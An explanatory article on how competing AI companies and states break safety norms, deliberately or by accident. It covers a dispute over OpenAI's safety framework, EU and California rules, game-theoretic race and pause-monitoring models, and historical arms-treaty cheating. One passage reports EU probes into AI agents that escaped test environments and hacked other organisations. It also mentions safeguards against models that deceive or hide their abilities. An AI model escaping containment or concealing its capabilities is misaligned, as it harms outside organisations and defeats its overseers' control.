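# Deliberate and accidental violations of AI safety norms by competitors

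## What are AI safety norms, and what counts as breaking one?

AI safety norms are restraints on how people build and use artificial intelligence. Some are laws, some are promises published by companies, and some are political statements by governments about their armed forces. The companies and states that accept these restraints compete with one another, and any of them can gain by breaking a restraint that the others keep. Breaches can also be accidental, as when staff hurry, misread a rule, or lack the means to follow it.

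A dispute from February 2026 illustrates most of the difficulties in deciding what counts as breaking a safety norm. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. This is OpenAI's safety framework, a published policy that ties levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of launching the model without the safeguards the framework requires at that level, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving people or hiding its abilities. If so, OpenAI had also broken a new California law. OpenAI denied the accusation, saying the safeguards apply only when high cyber risk is combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone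 over extended periods, which it believed the model lacked. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous".

So the two sides disagree about what the rule required. If OpenAI misread it, a further question is whether the misreading was honest.

### Five kinds of conduct

A safety norm is a restraint on building or using AI that an actor has accepted or that binds it anyway. It can come from a law, a treaty, a public promise or established practice. Good ideas that nobody has adopted are not norms. For example, a developer that doesn't test its model may be acting unwisely, but it breaks no norm if it never promised to test and its country has no law on the subject.

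Suppose a company has promised to finish testing a new model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. The test might measure how much the model could help someone make a biological weapon. It needs another three weeks, and a rival will launch on Friday.

A deliberate violation is a breach by an actor that knows the rule and chooses to break it. The executives commit one if they know about the promise, know that the test is unfinished, and release the model anyway. The violation is deliberate whether or not they lie about it and whatever their motive, even if they sincerely think the test is a formality.

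An accidental violation is a breach by an actor that meant to comply but failed through error, misunderstanding or lack of capacity. Here the company lets the rival go first, waits out its three weeks, gets a clean result and releases the model. A month later an engineer finds that a wrong setting had sent a third of the test questions to an older version of the model, so the company had unknowingly released the new one without completing the test it promised.

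A violation is reckless when the actor did not intend it but knew the risk and accepted it, for example to save time. Suppose a company has promised to finish testing a model before rollout. It chooses a Friday rollout and schedules the test for the few days before. The head of testing warns that the test may overrun, but nobody gives her the power to stop the rollout. The test overruns, and the company releases the model anyway. The violation is reckless because someone knowingly accepted the risk of breaking the promise, even though no one decided to break it.

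Circumvention means following a rule's wording while defeating its purpose. For example, a company that promised to complete a safety test before "release" might open a "research preview" to ten million subscribers, then finish the test before the official release.

The last case is rule revision, in which a company openly weakens its own commitment before the commitment binds, so that no breach occurs. On Wednesday the company publishes a new policy that allows the test to take place up to 30 days after a release, and on Friday it launches the model in compliance with that policy. The public gets the same under-tested model as in the other versions, but competitors and regulators have at least had notice.

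An accidental breach can become deliberate. If the engineer reports the wrong setting and the company keeps selling the model without rerunning the test, the violation is deliberate from then on. Timing also affects whether a policy change counts as a revision. If the company had published its new policy on the Monday after the launch, the policy would only have been an excuse for a breach that had already happened.

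OpenAI's critics objected to this timing. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, complained in a post that Nolan quoted that the company had neither admitted departing from its plan nor updated the plan before the release. OpenAI had put its clarification of the framework in the safety report released with the model. The company held that this changed nothing because the framework had always meant the same thing, while critics saw it as a revision that came too late. The Midas Project also argued that even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before launching. In the terms above, that is close to a charge of recklessness, because a company that knows its rule is unclear and releases a model based on the convenient reading has accepted the risk of a breach.

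### The norms in force in December 2026

The European Union has the heaviest penalties. Its AI Act requires all providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can perform many different tasks, to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Article 55, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, also requires providers of the most advanced models, which may pose "systemic risk", to evaluate them by standardised methods, have testers attack them to find weaknesses, and assess and mitigate systemic risks. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers, has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the office has opened one channel for complaints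 from outsiders and another for secure reports of violations from people who work with a provider. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, providers can also be fined for refusing the Commission access to a model it wants to evaluate.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires each large developer to write and publish its own safety framework and then follow it. Fortune (2026) puts the threshold at $500 million in annual revenue. The framework must address "catastrophic risk", which the statute ties to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage, according to ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) adds that developers must report certain safety incidents and notify employees who manage catastrophic risks of their rights. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, considers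 this a very low bar because a company chooses its own plan, may change it as needed, and must only avoid violating it or lying about it. New York's RAISE Act, whose duties begin on 1 January 2027, is similar in most respects.

The remaining norms have no legal force of their own. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to hold back any model whose severe risks they could not keep below thresholds set in advance. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described the one-page text as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding". Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the accord imposes no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of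 compliance. Governments have also endorsed political statements on the military use of AI, but the list of adherents has large gaps. *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (McBride and Thierer, 2025) noted that China refused to sign one nonbinding blueprint.

The table compares these. Its third column covers verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps an agreement.

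| Norm | Whom it binds | How breaches come to light | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Providers operating in the EU, with extra duties for systemic-risk models | Information requests, model evaluations, complaints, whistleblowers | The European Commission may fine up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers; the framework duty falls on those with revenue of $500 million or more | Published frameworks, incident reports, employees, outside readers | Up to $1 million per violation, by Morrison Foerster's summary; only the Attorney General can sue |
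| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Published frameworks, incident reports to the state | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | The companies that signed | The companies' own publications | No legal penalty |
| Company safety frameworks | The company that wrote the framework | Safety reports, leaks, watchdog groups | Reputation; in California, an SB 53 penalty as well |
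| White House accord (2026) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal team, external auditor, board committee | No legal penalty |
| Political statements on military AI | States that endorse them | No inspections | Diplomatic embarrassment |

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers. In October the Commission questioned the rival developers OpenAI and Anthropic about episodes in which their AI agents had breached test environments and hacked other organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expect formal proceedings in December or January, but a Commission spokesperson confirmed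 only the requests. The AI Act exempts some research, so the outcome may depend largely on whether the companies failed to assess risks during internal research, as those people suggested. The Digital Omnibus, the EU's amending law of July, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, but the duties for general-purpose models already apply and the power to fine their providers has existed since August, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains.

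According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House said after a meeting on 3 December that the accord's signatories had agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by the January date. A signatory with no auditor will have missed a deadline only after 31 December, so the question of why it has none arises only then. The commitment to a board review is harder to break because it requires signatories merely to aim for one. The government's next step is a report on the risks and opportunities of AI from a new interagency body, the Super Intelligence Force. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026)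 gives the deadline as 120 days, which falls around the start of February if counted from the announcement on 4 October.

The rows of the table overlap. A framework that a company wrote voluntarily becomes enforceable in California once the company publishes it under SB 53. In the EU, the Commission must take a provider's commitments under codes of practice into account when it sets a fine. Companies will probably write their promises more cautiously as a result, since the state may later use those promises against them.

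### Why intent matters

The most obvious reason is blame. The law already distinguishes degrees of blame, though it divides them differently from the five classes above. The EU can fine a provider of a general-purpose model only if it infringed the rules "intentionally or negligently". A company can be negligent without knowing of the risk, if it should have taken more care. So the Commission need not prove that a company cheated, and it could fine many accidental violations as well as reckless ones. It can't fine a company that took proper care but still broke the rules.

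According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 exempts false or misleading statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Morrison Foerster's summary of the penalties mentions no such exemption for a company that fails to follow its own framework, only that the amount depends on severity. On that summary, a company that broke its framework by mistake could owe a penalty for the breach, even if it owed none for telling the public in good faith that it had complied.

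Intent can also affect who is held liable. In a suit under Florida's consumer protection law, the Florida Attorney General seeks to make Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable for what the complaint calls "reckless and willful conduct". These are allegations, and they concern harm to ChatGPT users rather than a safety framework, but they show why an executive would much rather have broken a norm by mistake than on purpose.

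A second reason to distinguish deliberate from accidental violations is that it helps predict what a competitor will do next. A competitor that gained by cheating will probably cheat again when it has a similar incentive. One that misconfigured a test will repeat the error only if it doesn't fix the cause, and one that took a risk to meet a launch date will do so again in the next close race. McBride and Thierer hold that nations cheat on their legal commitments whenever their security or prosperity is threatened, and they conclude that the United States should accept no binding limits on its AI industry. If they are right, a breach by a threatened rival should be presumed deliberate until the rival proves otherwise. But they offer no examples to support the claim, and as worded it doesn't allow for threatened states that keep their commitments or break them by accident.

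The right remedy depends on both. Penalties can deter a deliberate violator, but they do little for a company that lacked the staff to run its test properly, and they may discourage its engineers from reporting the next wrong setting. Recklessness calls for changing who can stop a launch, and circumvention calls for a better-drafted rule. When a company openly revises a norm, there is nothing to punish, and the other parties can only bargain or adjust their own conduct.

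### Why intent is hard to establish

It is harder to judge whether a company broke a promise deliberately than whether a person did, because a company's knowledge and intentions are spread across thousands of people. In the worked example, the head of testing knows that the test may overrun, the chief executive has heard that it is "on track", and a lawyer has concluded that the promise does not cover previews. It is unclear which of them to treat as "the company". An executive who suspects bad news can also arrange not to receive it. Knowledge is even more divided in a state, where the diplomats who accept a restraint may know little about what a military laboratory is doing.

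Outsiders see only what the organisation makes public. OpenAI's spokesperson said that GPT-5.3-Codex had shown no long-range autonomy in "proxy evaluations", a finding the company's internal experts had confirmed. The company also conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Readers cannot tell from these statements whether anyone inside had doubts, or whether the safeguards were required at all.

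Companies also have an incentive to claim that a violation was a mistake. A company that knowingly broke an unclear rule will blame the rule's wording, just as a company that misread it would, and the vaguer the rule, the easier this is to do. The claim is therefore very weak evidence that the violation was accidental. Internal messages, test logs and employee testimony are better evidence, so the whistleblower channels in the table can help establish intent as well as detect breaches.

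The law can also penalize false excuses. A provider that intentionally or negligently gives the European Commission incorrect or misleading information in response to a formal request risks the same maximum fine as for the breach itself. A government that misdescribes its breach of a political statement on military AI faces no such penalty.

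## Why would a competitor break a rule it wants everyone to keep?

Suppose two AI companies have both promised to finish testing their models for dangerous capabilities before release, and both sincerely want the whole industry to do the same. Either may still break the promise out of greed, because a company that launches while its rival is still testing takes customers the rival would have had. It may also do so out of fear, if it expects its rival to launch an untested model and doesn't want to be the only one waiting. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a standard model for each motive.

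### Two games

In the prisoner's dilemma, both players do better if both keep a rule than if both break it, but each does best by breaking it alone. The name comes from a story about two suspects in separate cells. Each gets a shorter sentence by informing on the other, whether or not the other informs too, so both inform and serve longer than if both had kept quiet.

The assurance game is also called the stag hunt, after an example from Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag if everyone stays at his post, but any of them can leave to chase a rabbit. A share of the stag is better than a rabbit, so a hunter who trusts the others stays. A hunter who doubts them leaves, because he would get nothing if he stayed and they left. A hunter who voices his doubt also spreads it, because he gives the others a reason to leave first.

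The table's figures for the prisoner's dilemma come from *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), which models two countries that pause AI development. The figures for the assurance game come from *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which argues against racing to build superintelligence. The printed table in that paper gives the 2 to the player that keeps the rule alone, but the paper's text makes sense only if the 2 goes to the player that breaks the rule alone. The two columns use different scales, so payoffs can be compared only within a column.

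| Outcome for one player | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the rule | 2.5 | 10 |
| It breaks the rule, the rival keeps it | 3.2 | 2 |
| Both break the rule | 1.0 | 1 |
| It keeps the rule, the rival breaks it | 0.6 | 0 |

Fear that a rival will break the rule is a reason to break it in both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game. If the rival does break it, a competitor gets a higher payoff by breaking it too (1.0 rather than 0.6 in the prisoner's dilemma, and 1 rather than 0 in the assurance game). Greed is a reason only in the prisoner's dilemma, where breaking the rule while the rival keeps it raises the payoff from 2.5 to 3.2. In the assurance game, doing so lowers the payoff from 10 to 2.

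Trust alone can't keep players to a rule in the prisoner's dilemma, because a player who is certain that the rival will comply still gains by cheating. In the assurance game trust is enough, and a player may not need much of it. If p is the chance that the rival keeps the rule, keeping it is worth 10p on average and breaking it is worth 2p + (1 − p), so keeping it is better whenever p is above one in nine.

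Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, used the prisoner's dilemma to explain why states are more likely to cooperate when they gain little by exploiting others, lose little by being exploited, and expect others to cooperate. These conditions call for different policies. A fine reduces what a company gains by launching early, but it doesn't reassure a company that is sure its foreign rival, which nobody can fine, will launch anyway. That company needs evidence that the rival is complying, or some protection if the rival cheats.

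Both games are crude. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that they are usually inadequate models of conflict between states, and that theorists need better models of how to enforce agreements without a higher authority. The models below partly meet this need by adding the speed a competitor gains from cutting corners and the chance of getting caught.

### How skimping on safety wins a race

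*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts everyone.

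A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams with enmity 1 and a capability ceiling of 1 have both promised full safety, and neither knows how capable either team is. If they keep the promise, each wins half the time and nothing goes wrong, so each has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team quietly cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 51 percent, which raises its expected payoff by 0.01. But its AI now goes wrong one time in a hundred when it wins, which lowers the payoff by 0.005. The team still gains overall from the cut, and its rival has the same reason to make one.

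Teams stop cutting safety at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own choice. With n teams, a small cut of size ε raises a team's expected payoff by ε × se/μ, the extra chance of winning multiplied by how much the team prefers winning to losing. The cut also lowers it by ε/n, the extra risk multiplied by the team's chance of winning. The gain and loss are equal at s = μ/(en). In the example, that is a safety level of one half, so the race ends in disaster half the time. Each team's expected payoff is now 0.25, half of what it would have been under the promise. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, except that the temptation comes entirely from speed.

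By the same formula, increasing the number of teams from two to five lowers safety to 0.2 and raises the chance of disaster to 80 percent. Halving the enmity between two teams raises safety to 1, because neither will risk a disaster to beat a rival whose victory it could accept. Raising μ to 2 has the same effect, because with a higher ceiling on skill, skill decides the race and skimping on safety helps little. Armstrong and colleagues so suggest steering research towards methods that reward risk-taking less. They also recommend merging teams and building trust between them.

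"Racing to the Precipice" shows that disaster can become more likely as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. For two teams with capabilities between 0 and 2 and an enmity of 1, meaning each considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster, its formulas put the chance of disaster at zero if neither team knows any capability, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if each knows both. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, because it probably can't win otherwise. When both teams know both capabilities, the danger comes from close races, in which the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity. A leader that is 0.1 ahead therefore chooses a safety level of 0.1, which gives a 90 percent chance of disaster.

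What teams know about each other's capability can also determine whether extra teams make the race safer or more dangerous. When skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams make the race safer, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks. In most other conditions, extra teams make the race more dangerous.

### What rivals know about each other

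In that model the team with the highest score always wins, but real research involves more luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adapts the model to two states so that a higher score improves the odds of winning but doesn't guarantee it. A parameter m, called decisiveness, sets how much a lead improves those odds. A state that is 0.1 ahead wins about 52 percent of the time at m = 1, about 65 percent at m = 6, and more than 99 percent at m = 50. The 2013 model is the case in which m is infinite.

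Races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that the outcome depends more on small leads and less on luck, because competitors then have more reason to drop precautions to get ahead. Decisiveness also affects whether it is safer for states to know each other's strength. Two states that learn each other's strength compete less if they are far apart, but drop precautions if they are close. When small leads decide the race, the danger from close pairs dominates and open knowledge is worse than secrecy, but open knowledge is safer when luck matters more. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9, the switch comes at a decisiveness of m = 6.

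A law that makes developers publish what their models can do helps outsiders catch violations of safety norms, but it also lets rivals see how close they are to one another. Given these results, a regulator should worry about what rivals learn only if a small lead would be enough to win.

States in the model take even less care when the loser can also cause a disaster, which can happen if both sides run risky tests before either wins. Each state's precautions then also protect the other, but neither counts that benefit in full. With enmity at 0.9, equal responsibility for the risk and no knowledge of capabilities, each state chooses 45 percent less safety than in the basic model, unless it was already taking every precaution.

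Whether a competitor that is behind will gamble depends partly on how hostile the rivalry is. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2021), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that a laggard holds off from using a risky technology until it has caught up, provided that the rivalry is moderate or the laggard is not very capable. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the same work found that a wide gap between competitors lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high.

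A state's beliefs about its position matter more than its actual position. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union might have hundreds within two years. The United States thought it was behind and built missiles quickly. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the episode to show how a state that believes it is weak takes risks. The episode is weaker evidence about safety norms, because it documents a fast buildup but little about which precautions anyone dropped.

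### What it takes to deter a secret breakout

None of these models includes a monitored agreement. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, adds one in a November 2026 preprint. The setting comes from Plan A, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project for the United States and China to pause frontier AI development in 2035 and restart in 2040. In Gan's example, a leader and a follower six months behind agree to a 36-month pause. Each could attempt a breakout, secretly advancing beyond the agreed limits to gain a lead before the other can respond.

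The payoffs are those in the prisoner's dilemma column above, which Gan calculates from assumed values. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Full strategic control is worth another 4, which the countries split evenly if both pause or both advance. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither country advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Each country therefore gets 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 if both pause and 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 if both advance. If one advances and the other never responds, the first gets 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 and the second gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

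Now add inspectors, and let q be the chance that they catch a breakout while the other country still has time to respond. The other country will then resume its own program, since racing (1.0) beats waiting (0.6). A cheat that inspectors catch in time therefore ends up with 1.0, and one that escapes gets 3.2. Complying gives 2.5, so cheating doesn't pay as long as

1.0q + 3.2(1 − q) ≤ 2.5, which means q ≥ 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent.

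At that level a breakout would still succeed 68 percent of the time, but a competitor already gets a payoff of 2.5 from the agreement. A successful breakout would add 0.7 to that, and a failed one would subtract 1.5, so breaking out is worth the risk only if it succeeds more than 68 percent of the time.

The other country may find this less reassuring. If its rival's leaders miscalculate, or value control more than Gan assumes, they may try a breakout that will probably work. Limiting the chance of success to 10 percent would take about six times as much monitoring, which neither country would pay for under Gan's cost figures.

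Those costs determine how likely detection must be to deter a breakout. Inspectors produce findings at an average rate of m per month, and one must come within the response window, the time between the start of a breakout and the point when a response would be too late. If the window is w months, the chance of no finding in time is exp(−mw). Deterrence requires this chance to be at most 1.5/2.2, so mw must be at least 0.383. With a 12-month window, an average of one finding every 31 months (m ≈ 0.032) is enough.

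In the example, monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27m. The agreement is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will accept an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.0556. At that rate, the shortest window in which monitoring can still deter violations is 0.383/0.0556, or about 6.9 months.

### Why the agreement runs out of time

During the pause, both countries stop improving their models but keep installing chips. In the example, their compute (the chips and running time available for AI) doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating late in the pause therefore has far more compute than one that starts on the first day, and it takes less time to catch up with the leader. The response window shrinks as the pause goes on, even though the gap between the two countries' models stays the same.

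At the start, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, although it is only six months behind. It gets 81 percent of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader, and this help fades as the gap closes. The table shows what happens afterwards.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed to deter | Value of the agreement after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
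| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, and the agreement's value falls below that at month 18.9. At month 24, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but both countries would rather race than bear the agreement's burdens.

The date when cooperation ends depends heavily on the inputs. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts through month 31.8, and if it costs twice as much, the agreement can't start. Cooperation ends earlier, in month 10.9, if a country needs two months to restart its program after an alarm or if compute doubles every three months. If the agreement also commits the follower to match the leader's safety research, it lasts until month 25.5, because a safer pause gives both countries more to lose by ending it.

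Agreements are hardest to sustain between close rivals, as in the race models. A follower that has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind catches up in 4.4 months. At the baseline monitoring cost, no agreement between the two can work, even on the first day. If the countries are also equal in capability, one that cheats by advancing in secret takes the lead immediately, and an agreement can hold only if a breakout needs a long lead to be decisive. If the required lead is 12 months, cooperation lasts until month 12.4.

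Month 18.9 is unreliable as a forecast. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and small changes to the payoffs have large effects. If an unanswered breakout were worth 4.0 instead of 3.2, the same formulas would require a 50 percent chance of timely detection, and the agreement would fail from the start. The example also fixes the leader's response window at 12 months and assumes that a country loses its position by being overtaken. In Gan's simulation, a leader that sits out the full 36 months while the follower cheats still reaches the most advanced systems first, so a breakout would benefit the follower only if a temporary lead is useful in itself.

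The inspectors in the model are also better than real ones. Everything they report is true and public, and they never raise a false alarm. A false alarm could set off the race that the agreement exists to prevent. The model doesn't address whether anyone could monitor AI development this well. Each country in the model is also a single decision-maker with one set of values and full knowledge of its own programs, so the model doesn't cover a government whose military laboratory cheats without telling its diplomats. Finally, this is one paper by one author, and no journal has reviewed it. Gan used an AI model to derive and check the algebra and to write the code, and says he checked its output.

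The link between growing compute and a shrinking window is more robust than the date. It holds in every variation Gan tries that has a window at all, and it follows from the simple fact that idle chips make a later breakout faster. A pause that also limited chips would slow the shrinking but require a much more demanding agreement.

### Does racing defeat its own purpose?

Even with good monitoring, two countries could both race because each fears that the other will. Once the chance of timely detection passes 32 percent, a country no longer benefits from cheating a rival that keeps the rule, but racing is still its best response to a rival that races. Monitoring has turned the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, and Gan finds that mutual racing remains a possible outcome at every level of monitoring.

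Katzke and Futerman think the contest for superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, is an assurance game from the start. Advocates of an American race already believe that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that states are informed, rational and concerned above all with survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts these premises should also expect the race to go badly.

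A state that saw its rival about to gain such an advantage would have reason to attack the rival's data centers first, or to steal the research, which would erase the lead. A leader that avoided both would then have to control a hastily built system stronger than any army. An advantage that decisive probably requires very sudden progress, which leaves little time to work out how to control the result. If the leader did control the system, the few people in charge of it would have the same overwhelming power over their own country, so an American project to defend democracy could end democracy in America. A state that understood all this would prefer that nobody build superintelligence, and would hold back as long as it trusted its rival to do the same.

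The argument holds only if building superintelligence alone is worse than mutual restraint. In Gan's payoffs it is better, despite a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, because the winner takes all the control. By his formulas, with the other values unchanged, it would become worse once that chance passed 34 percent. So a leader who puts the risk at 20 percent faces a prisoner's dilemma, while one who puts it at 40 percent faces an assurance game. Experts disagree about how hard superintelligence would be to control, so two governments' estimates of the risk could easily fall on opposite sides of that threshold.

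Katzke and Futerman treat the concentration of power at home as a danger to the state, but the officials or executives who would hold that power might welcome it. The argument therefore works better for a government that weighs the interests of the whole country than for one whose leaders expect to hold that power themselves.

Even if every premise holds, fear of a rival can lead a state to knowingly risk losing control of superintelligence. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States believes there is a 10 percent chance that it would lose control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it considers Chinese superintelligence at least as bad as its own extinction, it builds. Katzke and Futerman answer that verification can supply the missing trust, even if it is far from perfect, because mutual restraint is so much better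 than a race. With their payoffs, as shown above, a state needs only a one-in-nine chance that its rival will comply for restraint to be the better choice.

The one-in-nine figure depends on how much worse it is to hold back alone than to race. In Katzke and Futerman's table the difference is one point, 0 against 1, but their argument assumes that the loser ends up at the winner's mercy. If holding back alone scored −50 and racing still scored 1, a state would have to be 86 percent sure that its rival would comply before it complied itself. The figure falls back to one in nine if racing is almost as bad as holding back alone, say −49. Their argument therefore requires leaders to believe that entering the race is nearly as dangerous as losing it.

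Yet a danger that great makes cheating harder to punish. They expect enforcement to rely mostly on the prospect of conflict, while in Gan's model a country deters a breakout by threatening to race. Gan also runs the game with the much higher risks of the scenario it is based on, in which a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. At that level of risk, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than race, so its threat to race isn't believable and no amount of monitoring deters cheating. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race more survivable, and cooperation lasts from then until month 10.4.

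## How have states deliberately cheated on arms agreements?

Governments have often signed arms agreements and then knowingly broken them. Some wanted an advantage over a rival that kept the rule, and some also believed, or said they believed, that the rival was already cheating. In five well-documented cases, the government hid or misrepresented what it was doing for years, so much of the evidence comes from foreign intelligence services, defectors and internal papers released long afterwards. In the most recent case, the accused government still denies the breach.

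### German rearmament under the Versailles Treaty

The Versailles Treaty, which took effect in January 1920, limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, submarines, military aircraft and chemical weapons. Inspectors from the victorious powers could go anywhere in Germany at any time. Germany had no part in the negotiations, and its government signed because it expected an invasion if it refused.

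In *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018) traced Germany's evasions for the National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank. Germany was too poor and unstable in the 1920s to support a large army, so its officers tried to preserve the skills, designs and factories they would need to build one later. They kept the banned General Staff under the name "Troops Office". Designers from the arms maker Krupp, working under a false name, developed tanks they called tractors. Lufthansa, the state airline founded in 1926, provided cover for air force training.

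Germany also moved some work abroad. German engineers developed submarines in the Netherlands, Spain, Finland, Turkey and Japan, and almost 1,000 German pilots, mechanics and engineers trained at a secret base in Lipetsk, in the Soviet Union. Some of this circumvented the treaty without violating it, because German companies were allowed to make arms in other countries as long as they shipped none to or from Germany.

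German liaison officers usually warned a site before inspectors arrived. Even so, the inspectors reported in December 1924 that Germany had rebuilt its General Staff and kept too much military equipment. Two years later Philipp Scheidemann, a former head of government, told the German parliament about Germany's secret cooperation with the Soviet Union. The Allies disbanded the inspection commissions the following month anyway. Britain thought the treaty too harsh, and France felt unable to act without Britain.

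Hitler expanded the secret program in 1933 and publicly renounced the treaty's military limits in March 1935. He then concealed that his forces were much weaker than he claimed. Britain and France protested but took no further action, and in June Britain signed an agreement that allowed Germany a navy 35 percent as large as Britain's. When German troops entered the demilitarized Rhineland in 1936, French forces could probably have driven them out quickly.

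### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. The United States had renounced its own biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union helped sponsor the convention and then enlarged its program, which could provide a weapon that its main rival had given up. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially made vaccines and medicines.

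In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The leak was an accident, but the spores came from a weapons program that violated the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union had signed.

Ford (2020), in *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, reviewed 36 years of US compliance reports while he was the State Department official in charge of arms control. In the first report, in 1984, the United States already accused the Soviet Union of keeping an offensive biological weapons program.

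Proof took longer. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the program's scale. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged it in 1992, 17 years after the convention took effect. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) attributes the delay to the convention's lack of verification and its reliance on states' self-reporting. Russia has never fully documented what became of the program, and in 2020 the US government still could not conclude that Russia had destroyed or converted all of it.

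### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to defend their whole territories against nuclear missiles. Each would remain exposed to retaliation, so neither would be tempted to strike first. Either side could build interceptor missiles in secret and deploy them quickly, but the large radars needed to guide them took five to seven years to build. The treaty therefore allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward. If one side started to build them elsewhere, the other would have years to respond.

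Soviet leaders reportedly decided in 1979 to build such a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, over 700 kilometers from the nearest border and facing northeast across Soviet territory. Former Soviet officials say the leaders wanted early warning of missiles and first considered a lawful site at Norilsk, in the far north, where permafrost would have made construction difficult and expensive. The leaders expected the United States to treat the breach as a technicality. Officials in the US Defense Department suspected that the radar was meant to guide a nationwide missile defense. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) concluded in 1986 that the radar was mainly for detecting and tracking missiles, and that it closed the last gap in the Soviet warning network. The violation was deliberate on either account, but breaking a treaty to save money on construction is less alarming than preparing a breakout.

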